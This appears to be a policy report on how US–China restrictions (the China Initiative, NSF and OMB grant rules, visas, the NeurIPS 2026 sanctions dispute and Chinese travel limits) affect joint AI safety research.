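Anming Hu's case was the first of the academic prosecutions to reach a jury, and it depended on a funding rule that is still in force. Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, worked on nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee and had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. An FBI agent began investigating him as a possible spy in 2018, and agents watched him for almost two years without finding any spying. In February 2020 prosecutors instead charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They said he had hidden the Beijing post from NASA, which had funded some of his research.

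Hu's job at a Chinese university mattered because of the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that stops NASA from paying for bilateral work with China, which NASA interprets as including work with Chinese universities. Prosecutors argued that Hu had cheated NASA by not disclosing a job that made him ineligible for its money. The defence replied that he had never meant to deceive anyone, and that his university had assured NASA that the grants complied with the law.

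The jury in Anming Hu's trial couldn't agree on a verdict in June 2021. That September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, because the government had not shown any intent to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had fired Hu before the acquittal and later reinstated him. Other scientists with posts in China could see that he had lost about two years of work despite being acquitted.

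### Why the department dropped the Initiative

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after a review. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department kept prosecuting economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to ASEE Prism (2022). Before the Initiative ended, prosecutors in two cases had asked judges to bar any mention of it because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy.

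Some Republicans have tried to revive the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with an accompanying report that directed the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said the passage was needed to counter Chinese theft of technology, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Lawmakers removed the passage after 82 groups objected, and a coalition of Asian American organisations welcomed the removal in Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal* (2026).

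Some lawyers think the Initiative has resumed without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that scrutiny of academics linked to China had risen sharply, though most investigations had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution towards civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports both views and describes a recent criminal case, in which Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty to smuggling *E. coli* samples and was deported after four months in detention.

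Defence lawyers see researchers who are in trouble, so they may overestimate how common that is. But they are also among the few people who would know about investigations that never become public. If they are right, a count of prosecutions will understate the pressure on researchers.

### What investigations did to scientists' work

The best evidence on the effects of investigations comes from medicine. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, began asking universities about grant holders who might have undisclosed foreign ties. This effort was separate from the China Initiative, although a few cases led to prosecutions. *Science* magazine reported in 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. Most of them never faced a criminal charge.

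Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, asked what this did to scientists in general, including the great majority whom NIH never investigated. Nature's *China–US research collaborations are in decline* (2024) cites the study, which covers more than 113,000 US scientists and their publications from 2010 to 2021. Some had previously written papers with partners in China, while the rest had partners in other foreign countries. The team compared how the output of the two groups changed after 2018:

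effect = (change for scientists with Chinese partners) − (change for scientists with other foreign partners)

Suppose scientists with Chinese partners and those in the comparison group both averaged 5 papers a year before the investigations. If the first group then fell to 4.9 while the comparison group rose to 5.2, the estimated effect would be a loss of 0.3 papers a year. Comparing only the first group's output before and after would show a loss of 0.1, because it would leave out the growth these scientists might otherwise have had.

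Scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others. The gap was clearer when the team took citations into account, so part of the loss was in the papers' influence. The gap was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and in fields where Americans had collaborated more with China. In interviews, scientists said they were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese colleagues.

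Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) look beyond medicine in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They estimate that US–China tensions reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2–6%. They also found that researchers in China cited American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. The drop in citations matters for AI safety because the two countries share ideas in that field mainly through reading. It also conflicts with Simon and Wagner's expectation that Chinese scientists would keep reading American papers. But citations are only a rough guide to reading, since a Chinese author might read an American paper and cite a Chinese one that makes the same point.

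Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) studied the Chinese side of these partnerships in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* After the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality than they otherwise would have, and worked with weaker co-authors. Both effects were largest for the most productive researchers. The group as a whole also shifted away from American co-authors and towards more basic research.

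Because politics disrupted these partnerships, the results are stronger evidence than AlShebli and colleagues' citation counts that joint work is valuable in itself. Fear may still account for some of the loss.

### How scientists felt about it

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, which included the Initiative's last months. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and about 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

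The last of these figures is the most worrying for the government's effort to learn about foreign ties. A scientist who gives up federal grants no longer has to fill in the disclosure forms, so agencies would lose that source of information.

The survey can't show how much the Initiative changed people's minds, because it had no comparable answers from before 2018 and no comparison group of other scientists. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the Initiative, helped run the survey, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. Scientists who consider leaving also may not go. Xie and colleagues found a rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists who moved from American to Chinese institutions, but they describe it as steady. A steady rise fits better with China's growing appeal than with a sudden shock in 2018, though fear could have added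 to it.

### The pandemic, China's growth and an older drift

Covid-19 disrupted laboratories and travel everywhere little more than a year after the investigations began. Jia and colleagues' comparison removes the pandemic's effects common to all scientists with foreign partners, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of China's border closure, which lasted until January 2023, long after most of Europe had reopened. An American biologist with a partner in Shanghai may have lost visits that a colleague with a partner in Munich got back in 2021. Flynn and colleagues found that the flow of Chinese doctoral students to the United States weakened between 2016 and 2019, a period that ended before the pandemic and mostly preceded the China Initiative, so neither can explain the whole decline.

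China's growth explains much of the fall in the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors. It explains Jia and colleagues' result less well, because they measured the output of individual Americans, which doesn't automatically fall when Chinese universities publish more. Growth could still have reduced that output indirectly if well-funded Chinese scientists no longer needed American partners. That would explain why fields with many US–China collaborations suffered more, but it wouldn't obviously explain why fields with more NIH money did too, whereas the investigations explain both.

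The third possibility is that the two countries were already drifting apart. Gallo and colleagues found that joint AI papers had been falling further below the number expected by chance since the 2000s. But Jia and colleagues' data start in 2010, which gave them eight years to check whether the two groups of scientists were already diverging. They found that the loss coincided with the investigations, so the older drift is a poor explanation for what happened to these scientists.

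Joint US–China AI papers kept increasing until 2021, three years after the China Initiative began. The investigations probably did fairly modest damage to scientists with Chinese partners, and probably explain only a small part of the fall in the co-authorship share.

### From medicine to AI

The effect is probably smaller in AI. University biomedical laboratories depend heavily on NIH, so a letter from NIH can end a career. An AI researcher who loses a federal grant may be able to get a better-paid job at a company. AI projects also tend to be shorter than biomedical ones and don't usually require shipping samples across a border. The most prominent recent prosecution in AI was of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer first charged in 2024 with stealing the company's trade secrets, and a professor planning a joint paper on jailbreaks would have less reason to identify with him than with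 Hu.

Fear may depend more on researchers' ancestry than on their field. Many researchers at leading American AI institutions studied at Chinese universities, so AI has an unusually large number of people with reason to worry. The survey by Xie and colleagues included engineers and computer scientists, and Flynn and colleagues' estimate covers science broadly. The effect therefore probably runs in the same direction in AI, but the size found in medicine shouldn't be applied to it.

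The loss could also be greater for safety practice than for AI research in general. Researchers worried about scrutiny can drop collaborations on politically sensitive subjects and keep those on subjects like image recognition. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons are among the most sensitive AI research. No study seems to have examined whether researchers dropped collaborations selectively.

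### From NASA's rule to a general one

The Wolf Amendment is much narrower than the rules now under discussion. It bars NASA and the White House science office from bilateral dealings with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises them. Congress has renewed it in every annual spending law since 2011. American scientists can still join large multinational projects that include China, and NASA funds little of the research behind chatbots.

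A second change took AI out of official scientific cooperation. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science and technology agreement in 1979, and the two governments renewed it routinely for decades. It lapsed in August 2024. That December, the governments signed a five-year version that covers only basic research between government agencies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and adds provisions on researchers' safety and data sharing. The agreement doesn't stop university researchers in the two countries from writing papers together, but it no longer provides a government framework for joint AI research, even on safety.

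The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic computer science at universities, went further on 8 July 2026, telling researchers in a letter that its money could no longer support collaboration with institutions on 12 US restricted-party lists. The Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments keep the lists, according to the University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). According to Ohio State University, the senior people on an NSF project also couldn't hold a post at a listed institution or take research support from one during the award. Applicants would have to certify that they complied.

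NSF used to judge partnerships with flagged Chinese institutions case by case. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, praised the ban and wanted every agency to follow NSF and the Pentagon.

SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes a *Science* report that the lists name hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories but omit a few important ones, including Tsinghua. That is a large exception for AI safety, since Tsinghua publishes more papers on the subject than any other Chinese institution.

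Universities have interpreted the policy's start date differently. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* gives 1 October 2026, the first day of the 2027 fiscal year. USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026) says NSF expected the policy to begin sometime in that fiscal year, when its updated grant rules took effect.

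### What the budget office's rule would ban

The broadest proposal, made by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 29 May 2026, would rewrite the conditions on nearly all federal grants. Most of the public argument has been about giving political appointees more control over who gets money. A short section, 200.220, covers foreign research.

OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would bar grant recipients from spending federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or institution. A covered country is one that federal law designates as a foreign adversary or a country of particular concern. China has both designations, though the section doesn't name it. A covered institution is one that is owned or controlled by such a country, appears on certain US lists, or has links to the country's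 military or intelligence services.

The ownership provision makes OMB's rule much broader than NSF's. China's leading universities are public, so OMB's rule would almost certainly cover Tsinghua, though NSF's lists do not. It might not cover a privately owned Chinese start-up that was on no list. Oddly for a rule about national security, an American professor could then use a grant to work with the start-up but not with Tsinghua.

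OMB's rule also covers multilateral activities, and it applies to travel as well as research. Contributors to the Singapore agenda on AI safety in May 2026 included a Chinese state research academy, so an American professor who wanted to attend such a meeting on a federal grant might need an exception. Unless a statute already authorised the activity, the head of the agency or a designee would have to find that it posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest. An agency might well approve travel to an AI safety meeting, but few professors would go through that process for a plane ticket.

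OMB justifies the section mainly by citing the Wolf Amendment. It argues that Congress has found that work with China poses a risk at some agencies, so a single standard would reduce the risk at all of them. That doesn't follow very well, because Congress has renewed the NASA restriction every year without extending it to NSF or NIH, and may equally have thought rockets were a special case.

The table compares the rules. Its last row covers a House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act).

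| Rule | Federal money covered | Chinese partners ruled out | Would it cover Tsinghua? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | NASA and the White House science office | China and Chinese-owned companies, in bilateral work | Yes | In force since 2011 |
| NSF letter | NSF awards | Institutions on 12 lists, and their employees | No, unless a list adds it | Announced for fiscal 2027 |
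| OMB rule | Grants and similar assistance from nearly all agencies | State-controlled, listed or military-linked institutions | Almost certainly | Proposed, and blocked through 11 December |
| SIRA Act | Federal research grants, contracts and similar awards | Listed institutions and people associated with them | No, unless a list adds it | A bill |

### Where OMB's rule stands

On 5 December 2026 OMB's rule was still a proposal. It had drawn nearly half a million public comments, and the Washington Post found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 were negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of how people view research with China, because the rule would change so much else about grants.

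Congress barred OMB from issuing this rule or a substantially similar one through 11 December, in Section 157 of a temporary funding law. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those margins overstate the opposition to the rule, because the same law kept the government open.

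In mid-November Congress still hadn't decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block* (2026). None of the funding bills then proposed would have extended it, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated appeal to scientists. If Congress passes a funding bill without the block, or passes nothing, OMB will be free to go ahead, but the rule won't take effect automatically on 12 December because OMB would first have to publish a final version. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wants Congress to put a ban in its spending law for the rest of the fiscal year, according to its *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026).

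A longer block on OMB might not prevent similar restrictions, because agencies can write their own rules. AIBS, an association of biologists, says that NSF's draft guidance no longer includes the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal, but that other agencies are still copying parts of the proposal into their policies. NSF announced its ban on listed institutions separately, and the ban doesn't depend on OMB's rule, so it could well survive even if that rule does not.

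### Which AI research the rules reach

All these rules restrict only the use of federal money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for most of their own research, so the rules barely affect it. OMB's rule covers grants and similar assistance but not ordinary government contracts. The SIRA Act would also cover research contracts, which could matter to a company that does research for the Pentagon, though it would restrict only what the company did with that money. Foundations can still fund joint safety work, and OMB explicitly says that grant recipients may collaborate abroad with non-federal funds. None of these rules stops Americans from reading Chinese preprints or downloading Qwen models.

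Federal and private money are harder to keep separate in a university laboratory. Suppose a professor in California wants to test models for deception with a colleague at Beihang, which is on the Entity List, and a foundation offers to pay. Her doctoral student gets half his salary from NSF, and she bought the laboratory's computers with a federal grant. She would have to show that the joint project used none of the student's NSF-funded hours and none of the grant's computing time. OMB's rule also covers indirect costs, such as the share of a grant that helps pay for the building. Many university lawyers would probably advise her to find a partner in another country, such as Canada.

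The rules therefore apply to only a small part of AI research, but probably to a much larger part of joint US–China safety research. The two institutions that publish the most safety papers, Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, are universities. The companies with the strongest models do a great deal of safety work, but little of it with Chinese co-authors, so exempting them protects few joint papers.

NSF's ban could also cut the ties that have lasted best, those with former students and postdocs, on whom joint work depends heavily. The University of Rochester warns its researchers that the ban will apply to former students and postdocs who take jobs at listed institutions. For example, an American professor who had spent five years teaching someone to run a safety evaluation could not use an NSF grant to keep working with him once he joined Beihang.

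## Visas, sanctions and who can attend AI conferences

An American professor who can't use a federal grant to work with a former student at Beihang can still meet him at a conference, if both can get there. Attendees may need visas to enter the host country, and sanctions can limit whose papers the organisers may accept. Moving a conference from San Diego to Sydney solves the visa problem but not the sanctions problem, because an American foundation that runs a meeting in Australia still has to obey American sanctions law.

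### What a conference adds to a preprint

Most papers at a large AI conference are already online as preprints, but acceptance shows readers which ones specialists thought were worth reading. The NeurIPS main track accepted about a quarter of its 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

Review can also change a paper. If a team at a Chinese university submits a defence against jailbreaks, a reviewer may ask whether it still stops an attacker who knows how it works, and the team then has to run that test or explain why it didn't. Researchers learn standards of evidence partly by answering questions like this and by asking them as reviewers.

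Reviewers miss a good deal, though. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* mentions an analysis that found invented citations, a sign of AI-written text, in many of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Readers often catch errors later. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine defences against manipulated inputs from papers that another leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, using the papers and code without needing to meet the people who wrote them.

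Companies also go to conferences to hire. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2015, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Recruiters from one company with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing spoke to candidates in English and Chinese.

When researchers can't attend a conference, the loss of informal talk is the hardest effect to measure. Someone presenting a poster may explain which version of a safety test failed, or admit that the scoring rule took four attempts to get right. People who already know each other can have these conversations by video call, so missing a conference mainly affects those who would have met there for the first time. But AlShebli and colleagues found that joint work between the two countries depends heavily on people who have worked in both, which suggests that being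 unable to attend a conference matters much less than being unable to do a doctorate in the other country.

### Visas for a week and visas for years

US rules treat short and long visits very differently. The table shows the visas that a Chinese AI researcher is most likely to need.

| Visa | Typical user | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 | Someone presenting a paper for a week | Ordinary interview and security checks |
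| F-1 | Doctoral student | Proclamation 10043 and checks of social media |
| J-1 | Visiting scholar or postdoc | Proclamation 10043 and checks of social media |
| H-1B | Engineer or professor with a job offer | Cost, and a limited number of places at companies |

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on F or J visas for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for or taken funding from an organisation that supports China's military-civil fusion strategy. Undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of Americans are exempt. The State Department can also exempt fields that would not help the strategy, but it is unlikely to exempt AI.

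The proclamation has no cut-off for old ties, so a bachelor's degree earned at 22 can count against an applicant at 40. The department has never published a list of the organisations covered. A Beihang graduate can probably guess the outcome, but someone from a university with less obvious military ties may find out only after applying. President Biden kept the proclamation in force.

The State Department said in September 2020 that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, and its figures show nearly 2,000 refusals in fiscal year 2021. Analysts at Georgetown University had estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Refusals may have been lower because the department applied the rule more narrowly than the analysts expected, or because people who thought they would be refused didn't apply. The totals cover all fields, so they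 don't show how many of those people worked on AI.

A Chinese researcher attending a conference in San Diego would normally apply for a B-1 visa, which the proclamation doesn't cover. A consular officer could still refuse her, most often because he doubts that she will go home, or order a security check that lasts until after the conference. The State Department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality, but it doesn't separate conference attendees from tourists, so those rates can't show how many Chinese researchers missed a conference.

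Most of the changes in 2025 and early 2026 also affected long stays. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Consulates stopped booking student interviews for about three weeks, and when they resumed, officers began checking applicants' social media accounts. But in August, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, so applicants had good reason to wonder which statement consular officers would follow.

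In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B work visas for people outside the country, and in February 2026 the government began weighting the H-1B lottery towards higher salaries. A leading AI company can afford both. A university hiring an assistant professor from Beijing is exempt from the lottery but would struggle to afford the payment. Also in September 2025, the State Department told visitors, including those attending conferences, to apply for visas in the country where they live or hold citizenship, so a researcher in Shanghai could no longer count on finding a quicker appointment in Bangkok.

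It is hard to tell how much these restrictions have reduced the flow of people. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at a leading American public university says he can hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more, and blames a chilling effect. Better jobs and laboratories in China could also explain the shortage. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the United States and China have extended their lead in attracting top AI talent of all nationalities, so whatever their effect on Chinese applicants, the restrictions haven't made the US unattractive to researchers in general.

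### Empty seats in Bremen

Evidence about missed conferences comes mostly from individuals. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that he has never been to NeurIPS, partly because a US visa takes him so long to get. He is one person, and not Chinese, but his case shows why even complete figures on visa refusals would miss people who decide that a conference isn't worth the paperwork.

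The best account involving Chinese researchers concerns the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the oldest in the field, which met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. Diego Calvanese, the programme chair, announced 669 registrations from China, two more than from Germany. But the reporter for *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, saw far fewer Chinese participants than that in the halls. Bo An, the deputy programme chair, told the reporter that strict officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visa applications.

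Neither man said how many visas were refused, and Calvanese noted that he had counted registrations, not arrivals. Some of the missing people may have registered only because a paper needed a registered author. Still, An was well placed to know why his colleagues were absent. He said the organisers were considering changes to the 2027 programme in Kyoto to allow more Chinese participation.

American policy can't explain what happened at a German consulate. Canada also refused visas to many African researchers who had planned to attend a NeurIPS workshop in Montreal in 2018. When a conference moves out of the United States, another country's consular officers decide on visas, and whether that helps depends on the country and the applicant's nationality.

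### From San Diego to Sydney, Atlanta and Paris

NeurIPS began adding sites abroad in 2025. The main meeting was in San Diego, with satellites in Mexico City, Copenhagen and elsewhere, according to Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025). The organisers said they added the Mexico City site because visas were difficult to get and the conference was crowded.

NeurIPS moved its main meeting out of North America in 2026. The meeting runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Visas were probably again part of the reason for the move, but NeurIPS (2026) emphasised the size of the conference and fair access for people around the world when explaining how it would divide places among the three cities.

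Each accepted paper in the core tracks comes with one guaranteed place, for the author its team chooses to present it. That author states a preferred city. If too many people want the same city, the organisers assign places partly at random, taking "necessity and preference" into account. A Chinese author who couldn't get a US visa would presumably have a strong claim to Sydney or Paris. A Chinese author assigned to Atlanta would have had at most ten weeks to get a visa, because authors could change their preferences until 30 September.

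Most of the workshop programme is outside the United States. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, which are smaller one-day meetings on a single subject, and placed 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. The acceptance rates imply that about 220 proposals were for Sydney and about 110 for each of the other cities. Nearly all the successful organisers got their first choice of city.

Holding a conference at extra sites can reduce contact between American and Chinese researchers, and organisers can't easily avoid this. A doctoral student in Pittsburgh with a small travel budget might go to Atlanta, while a student from Beijing who works on the same safety test goes to Sydney. Both would have attended NeurIPS, but about 15,000 kilometres apart. If most Americans chose Atlanta and most Chinese researchers chose Sydney, more people from both countries could attend while fewer of them met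 each other. Determining whether this happened would require attendance figures by site and nationality, not just totals.

### The wrong link

The sanctions affair of March 2026 began with a link in the NeurIPS main-track handbook, released on Monday 23 March. In the handbook, NeurIPS told authors that its foundation had to comply with US sanctions and would not handle papers from sanctioned institutions. The link led to a US Treasury search tool that covers the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, whose members NeurIPS believes it is not allowed to serve, as well as several milder lists.

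Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk appear in the tool because they are on a list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The list bars Americans from buying their shares, but following the handbook literally would also have barred them from peer review. The Wire China reports that the exclusion also seemed to extend to collaborators, so a student at an unlisted university could have had a paper excluded because one co-author worked at Huawei.

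An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) also gets the lists wrong, putting Huawei and SenseTime on the SDN list. If they were on it, NeurIPS could not have readmitted them simply by correcting its handbook.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the main professional society for computer scientists in China, told researchers not to submit work to NeurIPS and to stop providing it with academic services. The second request was the more immediate threat because conferences depend on unpaid reviewers. At three reviews a paper, the 2025 submissions would have needed about 65,000 reviews.

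Reviewers outside China were also refusing. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined for the first time. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she wouldn't review any papers that year, although her university was not on any of the lists. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. NeurIPS's first response, also on 26 March, was vague and didn't settle the matter.

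On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest organisation of scientists and engineers, stopped taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer count the conference's papers in its own project applications. In a commentary quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), it accused the organisers of "political sycophancy". *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST also objected to the use of a unilateral American list to exclude Chinese contributors.

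NeurIPS apologised the same day. It replaced the link with one to the SDN list and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. NeurIPS (2026) said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations and that its corrected policy matched those of ACM and IEEE, two large computing and engineering societies.

The explanation is plausible, since the mistake gained the foundation nothing. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive". IEEE did something similar in 2019, when it restricted Huawei researchers and had to backtrack after protests. An organisation that fears heavy penalties for breaking sanctions law has a reason to exclude too many people, and may not notice the harm until those people object.

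Tan welcomed the apology but still disliked the extent of American control over academic publishing. Roudi asked whether the organisers had ever sought a Treasury exemption. The question was reasonable because in 2004 the Treasury had reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Others suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States, which would do more about sanctions than moving the conference.

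### CAST did not follow

An American newsletter, *China's showdown with NeurIPS conference*, described the standoff as resolved, but only the organisers had changed their position. According to The Wire China, CAST still stood by its decision on 19 April, more than three weeks after the apology. It is unclear whether CAST relented later.

CAST's decision was also narrower than some reports suggested. The *Statement* (2026) says that NeurIPS papers no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for projects that CAST funds. It doesn't tell universities to ignore the papers in promotions, and it recognises their academic influence as long as Chinese societies evaluate them fairly. The travel money was to go to Chinese conferences or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. Researchers with other funding could still submit papers, attend the conference in Sydney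 and list the papers on their CVs.

The signal may have mattered more than the rule. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair, a role that supervises reviewers, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that someone would later call submitting "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places and for employers with different constraints. Submissions were due in May, so researchers had to decide while CAST's position was still new.

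### Who is on the programme

The conference opens on 6 December, and no count of its papers by country seems to have appeared yet. In 2025 Praas and colleagues published their analysis of the accepted papers during the conference, so a comparable count for 2026 may come soon. Tsinghua, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences were three of the top four contributors in 2025. A sharp fall in their contributions in 2026, without a similar fall at other conferences, would be good evidence that the boycott had worked.

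Chinese institutions dominated the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, with Tsinghua and Peking University in the lead, according to 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026). But papers were due in January, before the NeurIPS affair, so the result can't show whether anyone stayed away afterwards.

Chinese researchers still appear on the NeurIPS programme. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that he is the first person to give such a talk at the main venue while working for a university or research institute in mainland China. Lidong Zhou, an earlier speaker, worked in China but for Microsoft, and Jie Tang of Tsinghua took part in a panel. Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research labs. The next morning, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind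 and the University of Michigan is to speak in the same hall about aligning AI agents with human values.

The organising committee also includes people from Peking University and from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. The Ant Group member co-chairs the evaluations and datasets track, which covers work on new tests for models. These appointments show that the organisers kept working with Chinese colleagues and that some of those colleagues stayed, but not how many ordinary authors stayed. The organisers may also have made many of the appointments before March.

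### Who needs whom

The affair is good evidence that NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers. The organisers reversed themselves within four days, and they could hardly have replaced so many reviewers before the papers arrived. Other organisers also depend on Chinese researchers. Researchers in China were corresponding authors on 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that ACM published in 2025, twice their share in 2020. The Chinese societies' contribution to the reversal is less clear, because foreign researchers were also protesting and CAST acted on the same day that NeurIPS apologised.

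Chinese researchers need the conferences too. Recruiters and foreign colleagues recognize the value of a NeurIPS paper, and CAST avoided saying that such papers had lost their value. Submissions to IJCAI are some evidence that Chinese societies can't easily persuade researchers to abandon an established conference. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI from A to B in a ranking that Chinese universities use for promotions, yet Chinese authors sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 infers that people overestimate the ranking's influence. However, some researchers may have started their papers before the downgrade, and a lower grade discourages them much less than the fear of looking disloyal.

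Chinese AI conferences could gain influence over time. According to the former area chair, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of these conferences within weeks of the dispute to discuss how to make them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers couldn't always tie their fate to rules that others make. A new conference would take years to gain the standing of NeurIPS, but China already has enough authors and reviewers to support one.

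Safety practice would suffer mainly because Chinese and American reviewers would question each other's work less often. For example, a Chinese reviewer might ask why an American team's test for deception used only English prompts, or an American reviewer might ask how well a Chinese team's defence held up against a determined attacker.

Chinese researchers' leverage over NeurIPS also has a legal limit. The organisers could give way in March because they had gone further than the law required. If the US Treasury put Huawei on the SDN list, NeurIPS's current policy would require it to reject Huawei's papers, no matter how many reviewers refused to work or where the conference met.

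## Chinese limits on travel by AI researchers

An AI researcher in Hangzhou may need the Chinese government's permission to fly to Sydney to present a paper at NeurIPS, even with an Australian visa. China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies, according to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. Extending such limits to private AI companies is new, and outsiders know about it mainly from journalists' anonymous sources. Beijing has published two regulations that relate to travel, but neither contains the approval requirement the journalists describe.

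### What anonymous sources have reported

The Wall Street Journal, the technology site The Information and Bloomberg broke the main stories.

| What officials or employers reportedly did | Original report | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Advised against visiting the United States | Wall Street Journal, around 1 March 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs |
| Collected passports | The Information, March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff |
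| Required approval before foreign travel | Bloomberg, 26 May 2026 | Founders, executives and researchers doing important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| Required approval for relatives' travel | Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives |

Later accounts confuse some of the dates. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (May 2026) says that DeepSeek staff gave up their passports "earlier this year". But it also says they did so shortly after the R1 model attracted attention, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The passport story therefore dates from March 2025, as does the advice about the United States, which The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates correctly.

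The approvals could have begun at any time from January to late May 2026. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg's September story, puts the start at the beginning of the year, while the Taiwanese site Newtalk says only that it was earlier in the year.

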